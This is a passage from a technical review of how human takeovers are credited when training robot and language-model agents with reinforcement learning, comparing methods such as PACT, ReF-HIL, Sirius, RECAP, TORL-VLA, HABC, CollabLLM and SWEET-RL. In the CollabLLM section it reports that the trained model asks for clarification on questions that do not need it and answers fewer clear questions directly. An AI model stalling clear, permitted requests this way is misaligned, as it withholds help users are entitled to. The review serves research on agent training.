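The paper warns operators against "persistently providing long sparse interventions that lead to task successes". It says such interventions make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can destabilise training.

The paper gives no detailed mechanism, but the buffers suggest one. If the overseer takes over at the jam and continues until the part is in, every step recorded after the takeover leads to success. Those steps enter both buffers, so training samples them often, but the buffers hold no examples of the learner failing from the same states. The critic can then give the learner's untested actions similarly high values, and the policy moves towards whichever action the critic overrates most. If the overseer frees the part and hands back control, the learner has to attempt the insertion, and any failures go into the RL buffer.

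Luo, Xu and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Yet they also report starting with long, sparse interventions while the policy was immature. The two may be consistent if their advice is only against making such long interventions "persistently", but operators still have to guess when to stop.

Bad value estimates can also cause takeovers. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) identifies three main situations in which people have to step in during HIL-SERL training. In one, a critic error keeps sending the robot away from its target.

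### PACT lowers the targets before a takeover

PACT, the progress-based method by Liu and colleagues described earlier, keeps HIL-SERL's buffers and networks. In its progress model, step t of a T-step demonstration is t/T complete. PACT marks the start of the poor stretch before a takeover at t_a, the step from which estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The stretch ends at t_r, when progress starts to rise for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover if there is no such rise.

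The size of the correction depends on the state s_h where the person took over. PACT compares the person's action there with one drawn from the learner's policy:

D = max(0, Q(s_h, learner's action) − Q(s_h, person's action))

The target for each step t of the stretch then becomes

y_t = r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) − D exp(−3 (t_r − t)/(t_r − t_a)).

The correction is 5% of D at the start of the stretch and all of D at the end.

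In the running example, suppose the critic values the freeing move at 0.9 and the learner's wrong move at 0.95. D is 0.05, and the sloppy grasp's target falls from 0.855 to 0.805. If the critic values the wrong move at 0.85, D is zero and the target stays at 0.765, more than nine times the grasp's value to the learner alone. D detects only a wrong ranking at the takeover, so it misses an error that inflates the values of both actions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction gives a direction rather than a precise value.

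In the flagged stretches of rescued episodes, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the returns that followed on all five tasks, by 0.055 on average. PACT's critic underestimated them by 0.10 on average, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks. But these returns include the person's recovery, so a correct estimate for the learner alone should usually be lower. HIL-SERL's high estimates for these poor steps would be right only if the robot could already have recovered better than the person did.

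PACT's advantage was greatest on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where it succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10% for HIL-SERL. Averaged over the five tasks, PACT reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and training time from 81 minutes to 63.

An ablation on one task, inserting a block, separately measures the effects of the credit correction and the direct pull towards the person's actions. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the credit correction and 80% without the pull. Better credit assignment therefore seems to account for much of the gain on that task, though nobody has repeated the ablation on the other four.

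### ReF-HIL puts a floor under good actions

Lowering the value of a mistake does not teach the critic what a good action is worth. In a long task, the critic may undervalue what a person did in the first steps until the reward propagates back to them, which takes many updates. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second critic, trained separately from the one that guides the robot.

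The second critic learns from successful demonstrations, from takeovers that the person continued to success, and from failed episodes that a person marked as unrecoverable. It comes with a reference policy that imitates the better human actions. Write a_ref for that policy's action in state s and I(s) for the second critic's estimate of its value. The main critic has two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + A(s, a) − A(s, a_ref)

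B(s) is the main critic's own value for the reference action, and the rest is how much better or worse another action is. Leaving out some averaging, two losses shape these parts:

floor loss = max(0, I(s) − B(s))²

ranking loss = max(0, c + A(s, a_pre) − A(s, a_ref))

The floor loss raises B(s) when it is below the reference value and has no effect when B(s) is above it, so the learner can still discover that a task is worth more than it appears from the human data. The ranking loss applies to a_pre, the learner's action at each of up to ten steps before a takeover, and pushes its value to at least c below that of the reference action. The margin c equals the small per-step penalty in the reward.

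Suppose the human data contains careful grasps, and ignore the step cost in the returns. The floor keeps the careful grasp's value near 0.9 or above. With c = 0.05, the ranking loss allows the sloppy grasp a value of at most 0.85 when the careful one is at 0.9, so it leaves a value of 0.81 unchanged. Like PACT, ReF-HIL mainly corrects the order of the actions. That is enough for the policy to choose the careful grasp, but an engineer still can't tell from the critic whether the robot can work alone.

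The ten-step window can include good actions. When a step exactly matches the reference, the two A terms cancel and the loss has no effect on it, but the loss can still penalize a good action that differs from the reference.

The marked failures also supply something that a careful overseer keeps out of the log. When a person marks a state as unrecoverable, both critics learn that its return over the next h steps is

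F_h = −c (1 + γ + … + γ^{h−1}).

With c = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this approaches −0.5 as h grows, whatever the critics had inferred from successful rescues nearby.

The method also learns a region around human actions and sets the value of any action outside it to B(s) − c − ‖a − a_ref‖². This keeps the policy from choosing an untried action only because the critic overestimates its value. Inside the region, the policy can deviate from the person's action without a penalty.

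Luo, Wang and colleagues tested ReF-HIL on five robot-arm tasks, including unscrewing a cap and routing a cable with two branches. Its final success rate ranged from 91.7% to 100% and averaged 96%, compared with averages of 42% for HG-DAgger and 5% for HIL-SERL. ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. The final rates come from three batches of 20 trials with the trained policies, so they are weak evidence of how much results would vary between training runs.

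Removing both the value reference and the ranking loss cut success at cable routing from 95% to 46.7%. Removing the restriction on actions cut cable-routing success to 76.7% but raised success at assembling gears from 95% to 100%. On one successful cable run, after about five minutes of training, the critic's estimates differed from the recorded returns by an average of 0.136 with the reference and 0.648 without it, mostly because the critic without the reference undervalued early steps. This complements PACT's finding of overestimation, since a critic can overvalue the steps just before a rescue while undervaluing good steps far from the reward.

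Another test on the cable task added a penalty for departing from the reference action inside the permitted region. After about 70 minutes, that version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the original. Each version had only one training run, but the wide gap suggests that copying people can limit a learner's performance once it has useful value estimates to follow.

### Crediting the whole rescue on purpose

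In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) take the opposite approach and train the critic on the returns that episodes actually earned, rescues included, without labels for who was in control. In each state, the policy imitates either its own action or a stored one, whichever the critic scores higher. Wang and Wang argue that HIL-SERL's bootstrapping on the learner's next action dilutes the credit for good interventions.

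Wang and Wang's critic would give the sloppy grasp the full 0.81. On a real USB insertion task, their method still reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. The method can work because a careful grasp, at 0.9 in the running example, still scores higher than a sloppy one. The policy therefore copies the careful grasp if the buffer contains one and the critic is accurate enough to distinguish the two. Wang and Wang have planned but not yet run an ablation comparing their critic with a bootstrapped one, so the speed may come more from the imitation rule or from choosing several actions at a time.

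### How much can more training fix?

All these comparisons depend on how well HIL-SERL itself performs, which varies greatly between laboratories. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used it as the baseline for a system that automates most takeovers, and *Res-HIL* includes a separate rerun. The table gives final success rates on real robots.

| HIL-SERL as run by | Tasks | Lowest | Highest | Average |
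|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 10% | 85% | 58% |
| *Res-HIL* | 5 | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 0% | 17% | 5% |

The experiments differ in their tasks, robots and operators. The original ones also used little randomisation, as Luo, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and Liu, Yu and colleagues reached 100% success with HIL-SERL on six tasks without any randomisation. Other methods also do worse outside their original experiments. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* presents SiLRI, which imitates people more closely where their corrections seem reliable, and reports that it learns at least 50% faster than HIL-SERL, but SiLRI averaged 20% success in the ReF-HIL experiments.

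Training time probably explains part of the spread in results. In the *Res-HIL* rerun, HIL-SERL succeeded at a hard peg insertion 30% of the time after ten minutes of training and 94% after the full 45 minutes. Short training favours imitation, which may be why HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five ReF-HIL tasks after losing to it in the original study. PACT and ReF-HIL speed up learning, but it is less clear whether they also solve tasks that HIL-SERL never would. HIL-SERL still had a 0% success rate on two cable tasks after 45 minutes, but more training might have helped, since it had needed six hours to learn the timing belt task.

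More hours of training help only if they add the learner's own failed attempts to clear a jam, which are missing from the RL buffer. HIL-SERL's operators step in less as the robot improves, so those attempts gradually enter the buffer. Bootstrapping can then correct the value of the sloppy grasp, provided the robot still jams the part often enough to supply them.

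## Sirius, TORL-VLA and HABC: treating the steps before a takeover separately

HIL-SERL relies on later failures to correct what its critic learned from a rescue. Engineers who record whether the agent or the human controlled each step can act sooner, because they can see which of the agent's steps came just before a takeover. They can give those steps less weight in training, or not credit them with the eventual success. Either choice stops a rescue from rewarding the mistake that made it necessary. But some of the steps before a takeover were good, and the agent learns less from those too.

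### Sirius and the last two seconds

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presented Sirius, a system that trains a robot while it works. A person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the recordings become data for the next round of training. Sirius trains the policy to imitate the recorded steps, giving some steps more weight than others, and does not use a critic.

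Each step belongs to one of four classes: human demonstrations, interventions, the robot's ordinary steps, and pre-intervention steps, which are the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover. Write P(c) for the share of class c in the data and P*(c) for the share that the engineers want it to have. Every step in the class then gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

and training maximises the average of w(c) log π(a | s). The target share is 1/2 for interventions and 0 for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's ordinary steps get whatever remains.

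If the data contains 20% demonstrations, 15% interventions, 60% ordinary robot steps and 5% pre-intervention steps, the weights are 1, 3.3, 0.5 and 0 respectively. An intervention step therefore counts almost seven times as much as an ordinary robot step. In the running example, the freeing move gets a weight of 3.3, the insertion 0.5 and the sloppy grasp 0.

A weight of zero can change the policy even though it doesn't penalize any steps. If the learner grasps carefully half the time, retraining copies the careful grasps and leaves out the sloppy ones, so the next policy should grasp carefully more often. If the learner always grasps sloppily, its own data has no grasps worth copying, so only the demonstrations can improve the policy.

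The window's length is based on the operator's reaction time, which averaged about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, so a slower operator would need a longer window. Only one person operated the robot in each task, and Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and risk tolerance.

Each task started with 30 to 80 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of work and retraining. Sirius improved on the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The closest competing method also gave interventions extra weight but put all other steps in a single class. In simulation, success fell when the researchers treated pre-intervention steps as ordinary ones, which suggests that the separate class helps. The real-robot figures are less certain because they come from one training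 run per method and 32 test trials.

Sirius also tested a critic trained on the same data, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for intervention steps and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps. The resulting policy did much worse than the paper's own method. One likely reason is that the person always made sure the task was completed, so every episode in the data ended in success. When an overseer always ensures success, the final outcome can't be used to tell good actions from bad ones, and most of the remaining evidence is the timing of the takeovers.

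Rescued episodes were nevertheless the most useful to keep. When the researchers limited storage to 500 episodes, discarding those with the fewest interventions worked best. This matched or beat keeping every episode, which for one task meant more than 3,000, and training reached 90% success in half the time. These results are a good reason not to discard a whole episode because someone had to step in.

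Later systems have reduced the overseer's work further. *ARMADA* (2025), which detects failures automatically, cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so it had more room to lower it.

### RECAP keeps the whole episode

The robotics company Physical Intelligence chose not to treat the steps before a takeover separately. Its method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

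The reward is −1 for each step before the last, 0 for a successful last step and a large negative number for a failed one. RECAP trains a value function V to predict the observed return from each point in an episode. It does not bootstrap, and it does not distinguish returns that the robot earned from those that a person earned for it. V therefore reflects the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Amin and colleagues accept that an off-policy critic would be better in principle, but found this one simple and very reliable.

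They then estimate the advantage of each action by looking 50 steps ahead in the same episode, which is one second on their robots:

A_t = r_t + … + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t. Actions with an advantage above a threshold are labeled "positive", and the rest are labeled "negative". Usually about 40% of the robot's own data is labeled positive. During training, the label is part of the model's text input. When the robot is at work, the engineers set the label to positive so that the model produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

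Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. The hesitant takeovers in *ROVE* show how badly the assumption can fail on a humanoid robot.

RECAP's data differs from Sirius's in one important way, since it includes attempts that failed with nobody stepping in. For box assembly, each round had 600 autonomous trials and 360 with interventions. Apply those numbers to the running example, and suppose that every trial jams once and that a person clears every jam in the supervised trials. The share of jams that end in success is then

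(360 × 1 + 600 × 0.1) / 960 ≈ 0.44.

The learner alone would succeed 10% of the time. The value function can therefore assign a jam a low value, but how low depends on how often somebody was there to help.

Looking ahead across a takeover can also give a sloppy grasp as much credit as a careful one. If we ignore the cost of time and suppose that the learner grasps sloppily half the time, the starting state has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.72. An advantage computed only up to the jam gives the sloppy grasp 0.44 − 0.72 = −0.28. An advantage computed past the rescue gives it 1 − 0.72 = +0.28, the same as a careful grasp. On the real robots, this error can occur only in the last second before a takeover. An overseer who reacts quickly makes it more likely, because more of the recovery falls within a second of the mistake.

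RECAP's training on the robots' own experience still more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the harder laundry task. It's hard to tell how much the corrections contributed. On an easier laundry task, two rounds without human corrections raised output by 50%, and no experiment compared different ways of crediting the steps before a takeover.

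### TORL-VLA cuts the value at the takeover

*TORL-VLA* (2026) trains a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips. A frozen vision-language-action model generates a reference movement, and a small policy refines it during delicate stages such as closing a latch. The robot acts in chunks of ten steps, each lasting half a second.

The small policy has two critics. The task critic uses the ordinary target, so success after a rescue can still raise the value of what came before. The censored critic uses a target that stops at the takeover:

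y = R − c_int m + (1 − d)(1 − m) γ^K Q(c′, A′)

R is the discounted reward within the chunk, and d is 1 if the episode ends there and 0 otherwise. K is the number of steps in a chunk, and Q(c′, A′) is the censored critic's estimate for the next chunk. In practice, each critic has two networks, and the target uses the lower estimate. The mask m is 1 for a chunk in which the robot mostly acted if the person mostly acted in the next one, and 0 for every other chunk, including those around a handback. The takeover cost c_int is 1.

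When m is 1, the factor (1 − m) removes the bootstrap term and the cost applies. Suppose each action in the running example is its own chunk and γ = 0.9. The sloppy grasp earns no reward itself, so its target is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1. The handback leaves the bootstrap term in place, so the overseer's freeing move still gets 0.9 and the insertion gets 1. A careful grasp gets 0.9, which is 1.9 more than the sloppy one. The gap was 0.09 when the sloppy grasp received full credit for the rescue.

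Removing the bootstrap term alone would have lowered the sloppy grasp's value to 0, close to its value of 0.081 when the learner acts without help. The takeover penalty lowers it well below any return the learner could get, so the censored critic no longer estimates success. Its values combine expected reward with a penalty for needing help. RLIF applies the same penalty of 1 but has no task reward.

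The censored critic has less influence on the policy than these numbers suggest. It enters the policy's loss only through

max(0, Q(reference action) − Q(refined action)),

so the policy pays when its refinement scores worse than the frozen model's proposal. If the frozen model proposes a careful grasp, refining it into a sloppy one costs 1.9 (before weighting). If the frozen model itself proposes the sloppy grasp, keeping it costs nothing, because both terms are −1. Any push towards the careful grasp then has to come from the task critic, whose estimate for the sloppy grasp may still include the rescue. The censored critic protects the policy from making a good proposal worse, but it can't tell the policy to improve on a bad one.

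### What the TORL-VLA tests can show

The paper's diagnostics cover the stage in which the robot locks a latch. The data contains 162 episodes and 165 boundaries (points where the mask is 1), with at least one boundary in 125 of the episodes. On average, the censored critic gave −1.003 to chunks just before a takeover and 0.073 to the robot's other chunks, while the task critic gave 0.247 and 0.333. The small gap in the task critic's values would be expected if rescues were inflating them, but nobody measured what the robot would have achieved alone from those points.

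The paper also reports how well each critic separates the two kinds of chunk. Given a random chunk of each kind, the censored critic rates the one before the takeover lower 99.9% of the time, and the task critic does so 62.1% of the time. Training had already set the target for those same boundary chunks to about −1, so the censored critic's score shows only that it learned its labels. Predicting takeovers in new episodes would be a harder and more useful test.

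The mask seems to miss most takeovers. In the last 100 training episodes, the person averaged 10.7 takeovers per episode, or more than 1,000 in all. Even if all 165 boundaries fell in those episodes, the mask would have caught only about 15% of the takeovers. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps many takeovers were too short to fill half a chunk, or came so close together that the robot seldom controlled most of a chunk in between. Credit for success can still pass back through an unmasked takeover, even in the censored critic.

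An ablation removed the censored critic and kept the rest of the system. Each version made 30 attempts at each task.

| Task | Without the censored critic | With it | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 27 | 30 | 0.24 |
| Closing a latch | 26 | 29 | 0.35 |
| Moving an egg | 28 | 30 | 0.49 |
| All three | 81 of 90 | 89 of 90 | 0.02 |

The probabilities come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates in small samples. No single task provides good evidence that the censored critic helped, since 27 successes against 30 could easily be luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the three tasks together. But the test accounts only for variation between attempts by the same trained robots. Each version also collected its own training data, and another training run might have changed the result by as much as eight successes.

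The person also intervened in fewer episodes with the censored critic. Over the last 100 training episodes on the latch, 29% needed no intervention, compared with 11% without that critic. The person decided when to step in, so their patience could have affected both figures.

Other parts of the system produced the larger gains. When the robot had to do all three tasks in sequence, the full system succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 21 for its frozen model alone and 12 for a standard model without touch input.

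### HABC labels only what follows the last handback

HABC, a method by Fang and colleagues, gives an outcome label only to the steps the learner takes after the human last hands back control, and it does not penalize the takeover. If nobody intervened, the whole episode gets the label. The policy imitates the intervention, and HABC stores the learner's earlier steps without a label.

These labels train an estimate p of the probability that the learner will succeed from a given state. A separate estimate predicts how many steps remain, using only successful data, and this one does learn from successful interventions. HABC combines them into a weight for imitating each of the learner's successful steps:

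g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e)

A_v is the change in the log-odds of success over the step. A_e measures progress and is zero when a step brings the end exactly one step closer. If a step raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.73, A_v is about 1. With A_e at zero, the weight is 1 + tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.46, so the policy copies this step more strongly than average. When success is already likely, A_e mostly determines the weight, and the policy mainly learns to be faster. Steps from failed attempts get a weight of zero.

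Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot, with 50 trials for each result. The starting policy had learned from 200 demonstrations per task.

| Task | Starting policy | After the first phase of HABC | Best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling and zipping a pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Packing a snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

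The gains are large, but they are weak evidence about the credit rule. The last column shows the best version of HABC from several further rounds, with more data than any competing method received. HABC also performed best in the first phase, when every method had the same budget. The most relevant competitor adapted RECAP's filtering and had no special rule for interventions. It also used a single critic instead of two estimates, and it discarded actions below a threshold, whereas HABC gives them a lower weight. Any of these differences could explain the result. A proper test would be to train HABC twice, once with its own rule and once with the outcome label on every step, but Fang and colleagues report no such comparison.

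The way they collected data may also have limited the rule's effect. In about half of the attempts that were going wrong, the operator took over and completed the task. These episodes have no stretch after a handback, so no part of them gets an outcome label. For them, HABC's rule amounts to imitating the operator and leaving the robot's part out of the estimate of success.

When the robot finishes the job after a handback, the "success" label is only a training signal and doesn't improve the robot's record. *Physical AI* recommends counting such an episode as assisted.

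### What censoring throws away

In statistics, an observation is censored when the record stops before the outcome is known, for example because a patient left a drug trial early. A takeover censors the learner's attempt, because nobody finds out what the learner would have done next. Statisticians can usually handle censoring when patients leave for reasons unrelated to their health, but overseers take over because they expect a failure.

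The methods differ in how much they lose when some of the steps before a takeover were good, or when the overseer's timing was off. The next table applies each method to three actions. The TORL-VLA figures use its discount of 0.99 per step and assume that all the steps belong to the same delicate stage and that the policy reliably goes on to the takeover.

| Method | Good action 10 seconds before a takeover | Mistake 3 seconds before a takeover | Good action just before a needless takeover |
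|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius | Ordinary weight | Ordinary weight | Weight of 0 |
| RECAP | Label depends on the next second | Label depends on the next second | Label depends on the next second, including the person's part |
| TORL-VLA, censored critic | About −0.15 | About −0.61 | −1 |
| HABC | No outcome label | No outcome label | No outcome label |

HABC's biggest loss is the information from good early work. If a robot packs three items correctly but then tangles the drawstring and a person fixes it, the three placements get no outcome label, even though they had nothing to do with the tangle. In longer tasks, a person is more likely to intervene at some point, so more good work goes unlabelled. In the latch data from TORL-VLA, HABC's rule would have left the robot's opening steps unlabelled in at least 77% of episodes. Sirius avoids most of this loss by dropping only the last two seconds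 before a takeover.

TORL-VLA's censored critic also doesn't credit those early steps with the success that followed, and instead assigns them part of the takeover penalty. Using a separate critic for each short stage limits this problem, since a bad takeover at the latch can't lower the value of placing the cup.

Late takeovers affect Sirius most. If the overseer needs three seconds to notice a mistake, the mistake falls outside the window and the policy keeps imitating it. Sirius instead gives zero weight to what the robot did after the mistake, which may include a sensible attempt to recover. The fading penalty in *Res-HIL* has a less abrupt cutoff, but engineers still have to choose its length in advance. PACT, the method by Liu, Liu and colleagues that looks for the point where progress began to fall, can reach further back when the overseer is slow, provided its progress model detects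 the mistake.

It can even be unclear when a recovery begins. *ROVE* also tested moving its failure penalty from the end of the operator's adaptation stage to the start of the takeover. With the longer of two settings for how far the critic looks ahead, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. The paper argues that the earlier boundary mixes the operator's fumbling into the recovery. This is plausible, but the difference is three attempts out of 20.

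Needless takeovers are a more serious problem for any method that penalizes takeovers. *TORL-VLA* lists as a limitation its assumption that an intervention reliably signals a coming failure. In the running example, suppose the overseer also takes over after one careful grasp in ten. The careful grasp's average target in the censored critic falls to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71. It still ranks far above the sloppy grasp, so scattered needless takeovers do little harm.

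Later data can't correct a consistent false alarm. Suppose the robot discovers a good grasp from the left side, but it looks wrong to the overseer, who always stops the robot before it can show that the grasp works. The censored critic gives that grasp −1, Sirius gives it no weight and HABC gives it no label. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* warns that takeovers reflect the operator's habits and attention as well as real risk, and that using a takeover predictor as a reward can make a robot avoid even harmless movements through open space.

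### Letting some attempts fail

Leaving out the outcome brings back the bias described earlier, though it looks more cautious than penalizing a takeover. If an overseer steps in only before failures, the record contains only successes. In 200 episodes of the running example, a learner that grasps carefully half the time succeeds after all 100 careful grasps. Without the overseer, it would clear 10 of the 100 jams and fail at the other 90, so its true success rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%.

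If the overseer rescued exactly those 90 by finishing the task, HABC's labels would put the rate at 100%.

Fang and colleagues partly avoid this by letting about half of the failing attempts run to the end. With 45 rescues and 45 recorded failures, 110 of 155 episodes are labelled as successes, or 71%. For the jammed state, the figure is 10 of 55, or 18%, compared with a true rate of 10%. Both estimates are still too high, but they are far better than an estimate from rescued robots alone.

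If the overseer chooses at random which failing attempts to rescue, engineers can correct the remaining error by counting each recorded failure twice. The 45 recorded failures then represent all 90, and the estimate is 110 out of 200, the correct 55%. This correction requires a record of how often the overseer let the robot fail, and it doesn't work if the overseer allows only harmless failures. In that case, the overseer will step in whenever the robot might break something expensive, so the data will contain no failures of that kind to count twice.

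## Language-model agents that share a task with a user

A language-model agent writes code or operates a browser by producing text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension with explicit handoffs between agent and user. The agent displays its next click or entry for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. A user who objects can pause the agent, take a few steps by hand and press "resume". In one task, the agent could not find a forum called "space", so the user navigated to it, and the agent then found the right post and its comments.

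*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the SWE-chat data and found that users had also changed the code themselves in 59.0% of sessions.

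Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some stepped in because they had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when they saw what the agent was doing. Users may also change what they want partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) simulates this by inserting a message at a set point in a recorded session. RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover, would penalise the agent in all these cases.

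### One reward for every token

The log of a session is one long text that contains the user's messages, the output of tools and the agent's own tokens. Engineers usually mask everything the agent did not write, which means leaving it out of the training loss. Write y_i for token i, and let m_i be 1 if the agent produced it and 0 otherwise. A basic policy-gradient loss is then

L = −Σ_i m_i A log π(y_i | y_1 … y_{i−1}).

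The user's tokens serve only as context for the agent's predictions, so the agent learns how to respond to a correction without learning to write the user's messages.

The mask determines which tokens the agent learns from, and the advantage A determines whether they become more or less likely. Researchers often give the whole session one reward, such as 1 if the final tests pass, and set A to that reward minus the average reward over several attempts at the task. Every agent token then gets the same A, including those before the user's repair. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard methods designed for single replies don't explicitly assign credit across turns.

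The running example can also describe a coding session. A careless edit (the sloppy grasp) breaks the build, the user repairs it (the freeing move), and the agent finishes the job. If the user repairs every broken build and there is no discounting, all attempts earn 1, so every A is 0 and the agent learns nothing about the edit.

Suppose instead that the agent edits carelessly half the time and the user repairs half of the broken builds. The agent repairs each of the others itself with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.775, so a session in which the user repairs the build has A = 0.225, and training reinforces the careless edit as strongly as a careful one. Careless edits become less likely overall only because some builds stay broken, and those sessions have A = −0.775.

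Masking also requires a control-source label, which records whether the user or the agent acted, and this label may be missing. CowPilot translates the user's clicks into the agent's action format and adds them to the agent's history so that the agent doesn't repeat the user's work. Engineers who trained on such histories without recording who acted would reward the agent for the user's clicks. If a user edits a file without comment, the change appears only when the agent next reads the file. The mask covers that text, but the text doesn't show that the user took over.

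### CollabLLM scores a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply its own score. They keep the conversation up to that reply fixed, and a second language model plays the user and continues it with the agent. The score of reply m_j is the average quality of these simulated continuations:

MR(m_j) = E[R(t_1 … t_j, t_{j+1} … t_K)]

Here t_1 … t_j are the turns so far, including the reply, and the average is over possible later turns. R is a measure of success at the user's goal plus a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a length penalty. The penalty is λ times the number of tokens, capped at 1. The simulation covers only the next few turns to limit computation, and two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

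In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the agent writes code immediately, wrongly assuming that the user wants common words removed. In another, it asks about the user's requirements. Both replies score zero on immediate success, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code, but the question scores much higher on the multi-turn measure.

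Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table shows one of their four trained versions.

| Benchmark | Measure | Prompted model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | Similarity to a target article (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code | Share of code that passes | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving maths problems | Accuracy | 12.5% | 16.5% |

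CollabLLM's main result, an 18.5% average improvement, is relative. In maths, a relative gain of 32% means eight more correct answers out of 200. A study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant provides stronger evidence. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model, so training with a simulated user also improved results for real users. However, the model can ask for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

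The score measures how well the agent and the user do together. If the simulated user repaired every broken build, a careless edit would still get credit for the final success. The length penalty counteracts this by subtracting λ for each token the user has to read or write. If a repair added 400 tokens and λ were 0.0005, the careless edit would score 0.2 less than a careful one.

### SWEET-RL trains a critic that has seen the answer

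Zhou and colleagues train a critic on recorded sessions and give it information the agent doesn't have. In the coding half of their benchmark, ColBench, the agent has up to ten exchanges with a simulated user before it submits a Python function. The user can see a reference solution and answers questions about it but writes no code. The agent earns 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the other half, the agent designs a web page and is scored on how closely the page matches a reference page.

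For the coding task, the critic is a language model that reads the conversation o_t, the agent's reply a_t and the reference solution c. It estimates the reply's advantage by averaging over the reply's L tokens:

A(o_t, a_t, c) = (1/L) Σ_l log [π_θ(token l | o_t, earlier tokens, c) / π_ref(token l | o_t, earlier tokens, c)]

π_θ is the critic and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. A reply gets a high advantage if the critic finds it more likely than the frozen copy does. Training uses pairs of sessions on the same task, one with a higher reward (+) and one with a lower reward (−), and minimises

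−log σ(β Σ_t A_t⁺ − β Σ_t A_t⁻),

where σ converts the difference into a probability and β sets the scale. Nobody labels individual turns. If both sessions open with the same question, its advantage cancels out and the critic has to explain the result by later turns. Over many pairs, it learns which kinds of reply lead to success.

Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible replies at each turn and rank them with the critic. They then train the agent to favor a reply from the top half over one from the bottom half. Trained this way, the same 8-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues used reached a 40.4% success rate on the coding task, equal to GPT-4o, a much larger model. A method that compared whole sessions without a critic reached 34.4%, and imitating successful sessions reached 28.2%. On the web-page task, the model's designs beat GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for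 whole-session comparison.

When the critic could not see the reference solution, success on the coding task fell to 31.2%, worse than with no critic. Much of the gain therefore comes from giving the critic what the user knows. ColBench's simulated user never repairs anything, so the results show that SWEET-RL can credit a useful question but can't show whether it would penalise a mistake that the user later repairs. If a user repaired the agent's careless edit and the session succeeded, the edit would be part of the winning session in a pair. A critic with the reference solution might still give the edit a low score.

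### Training on what real users do

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

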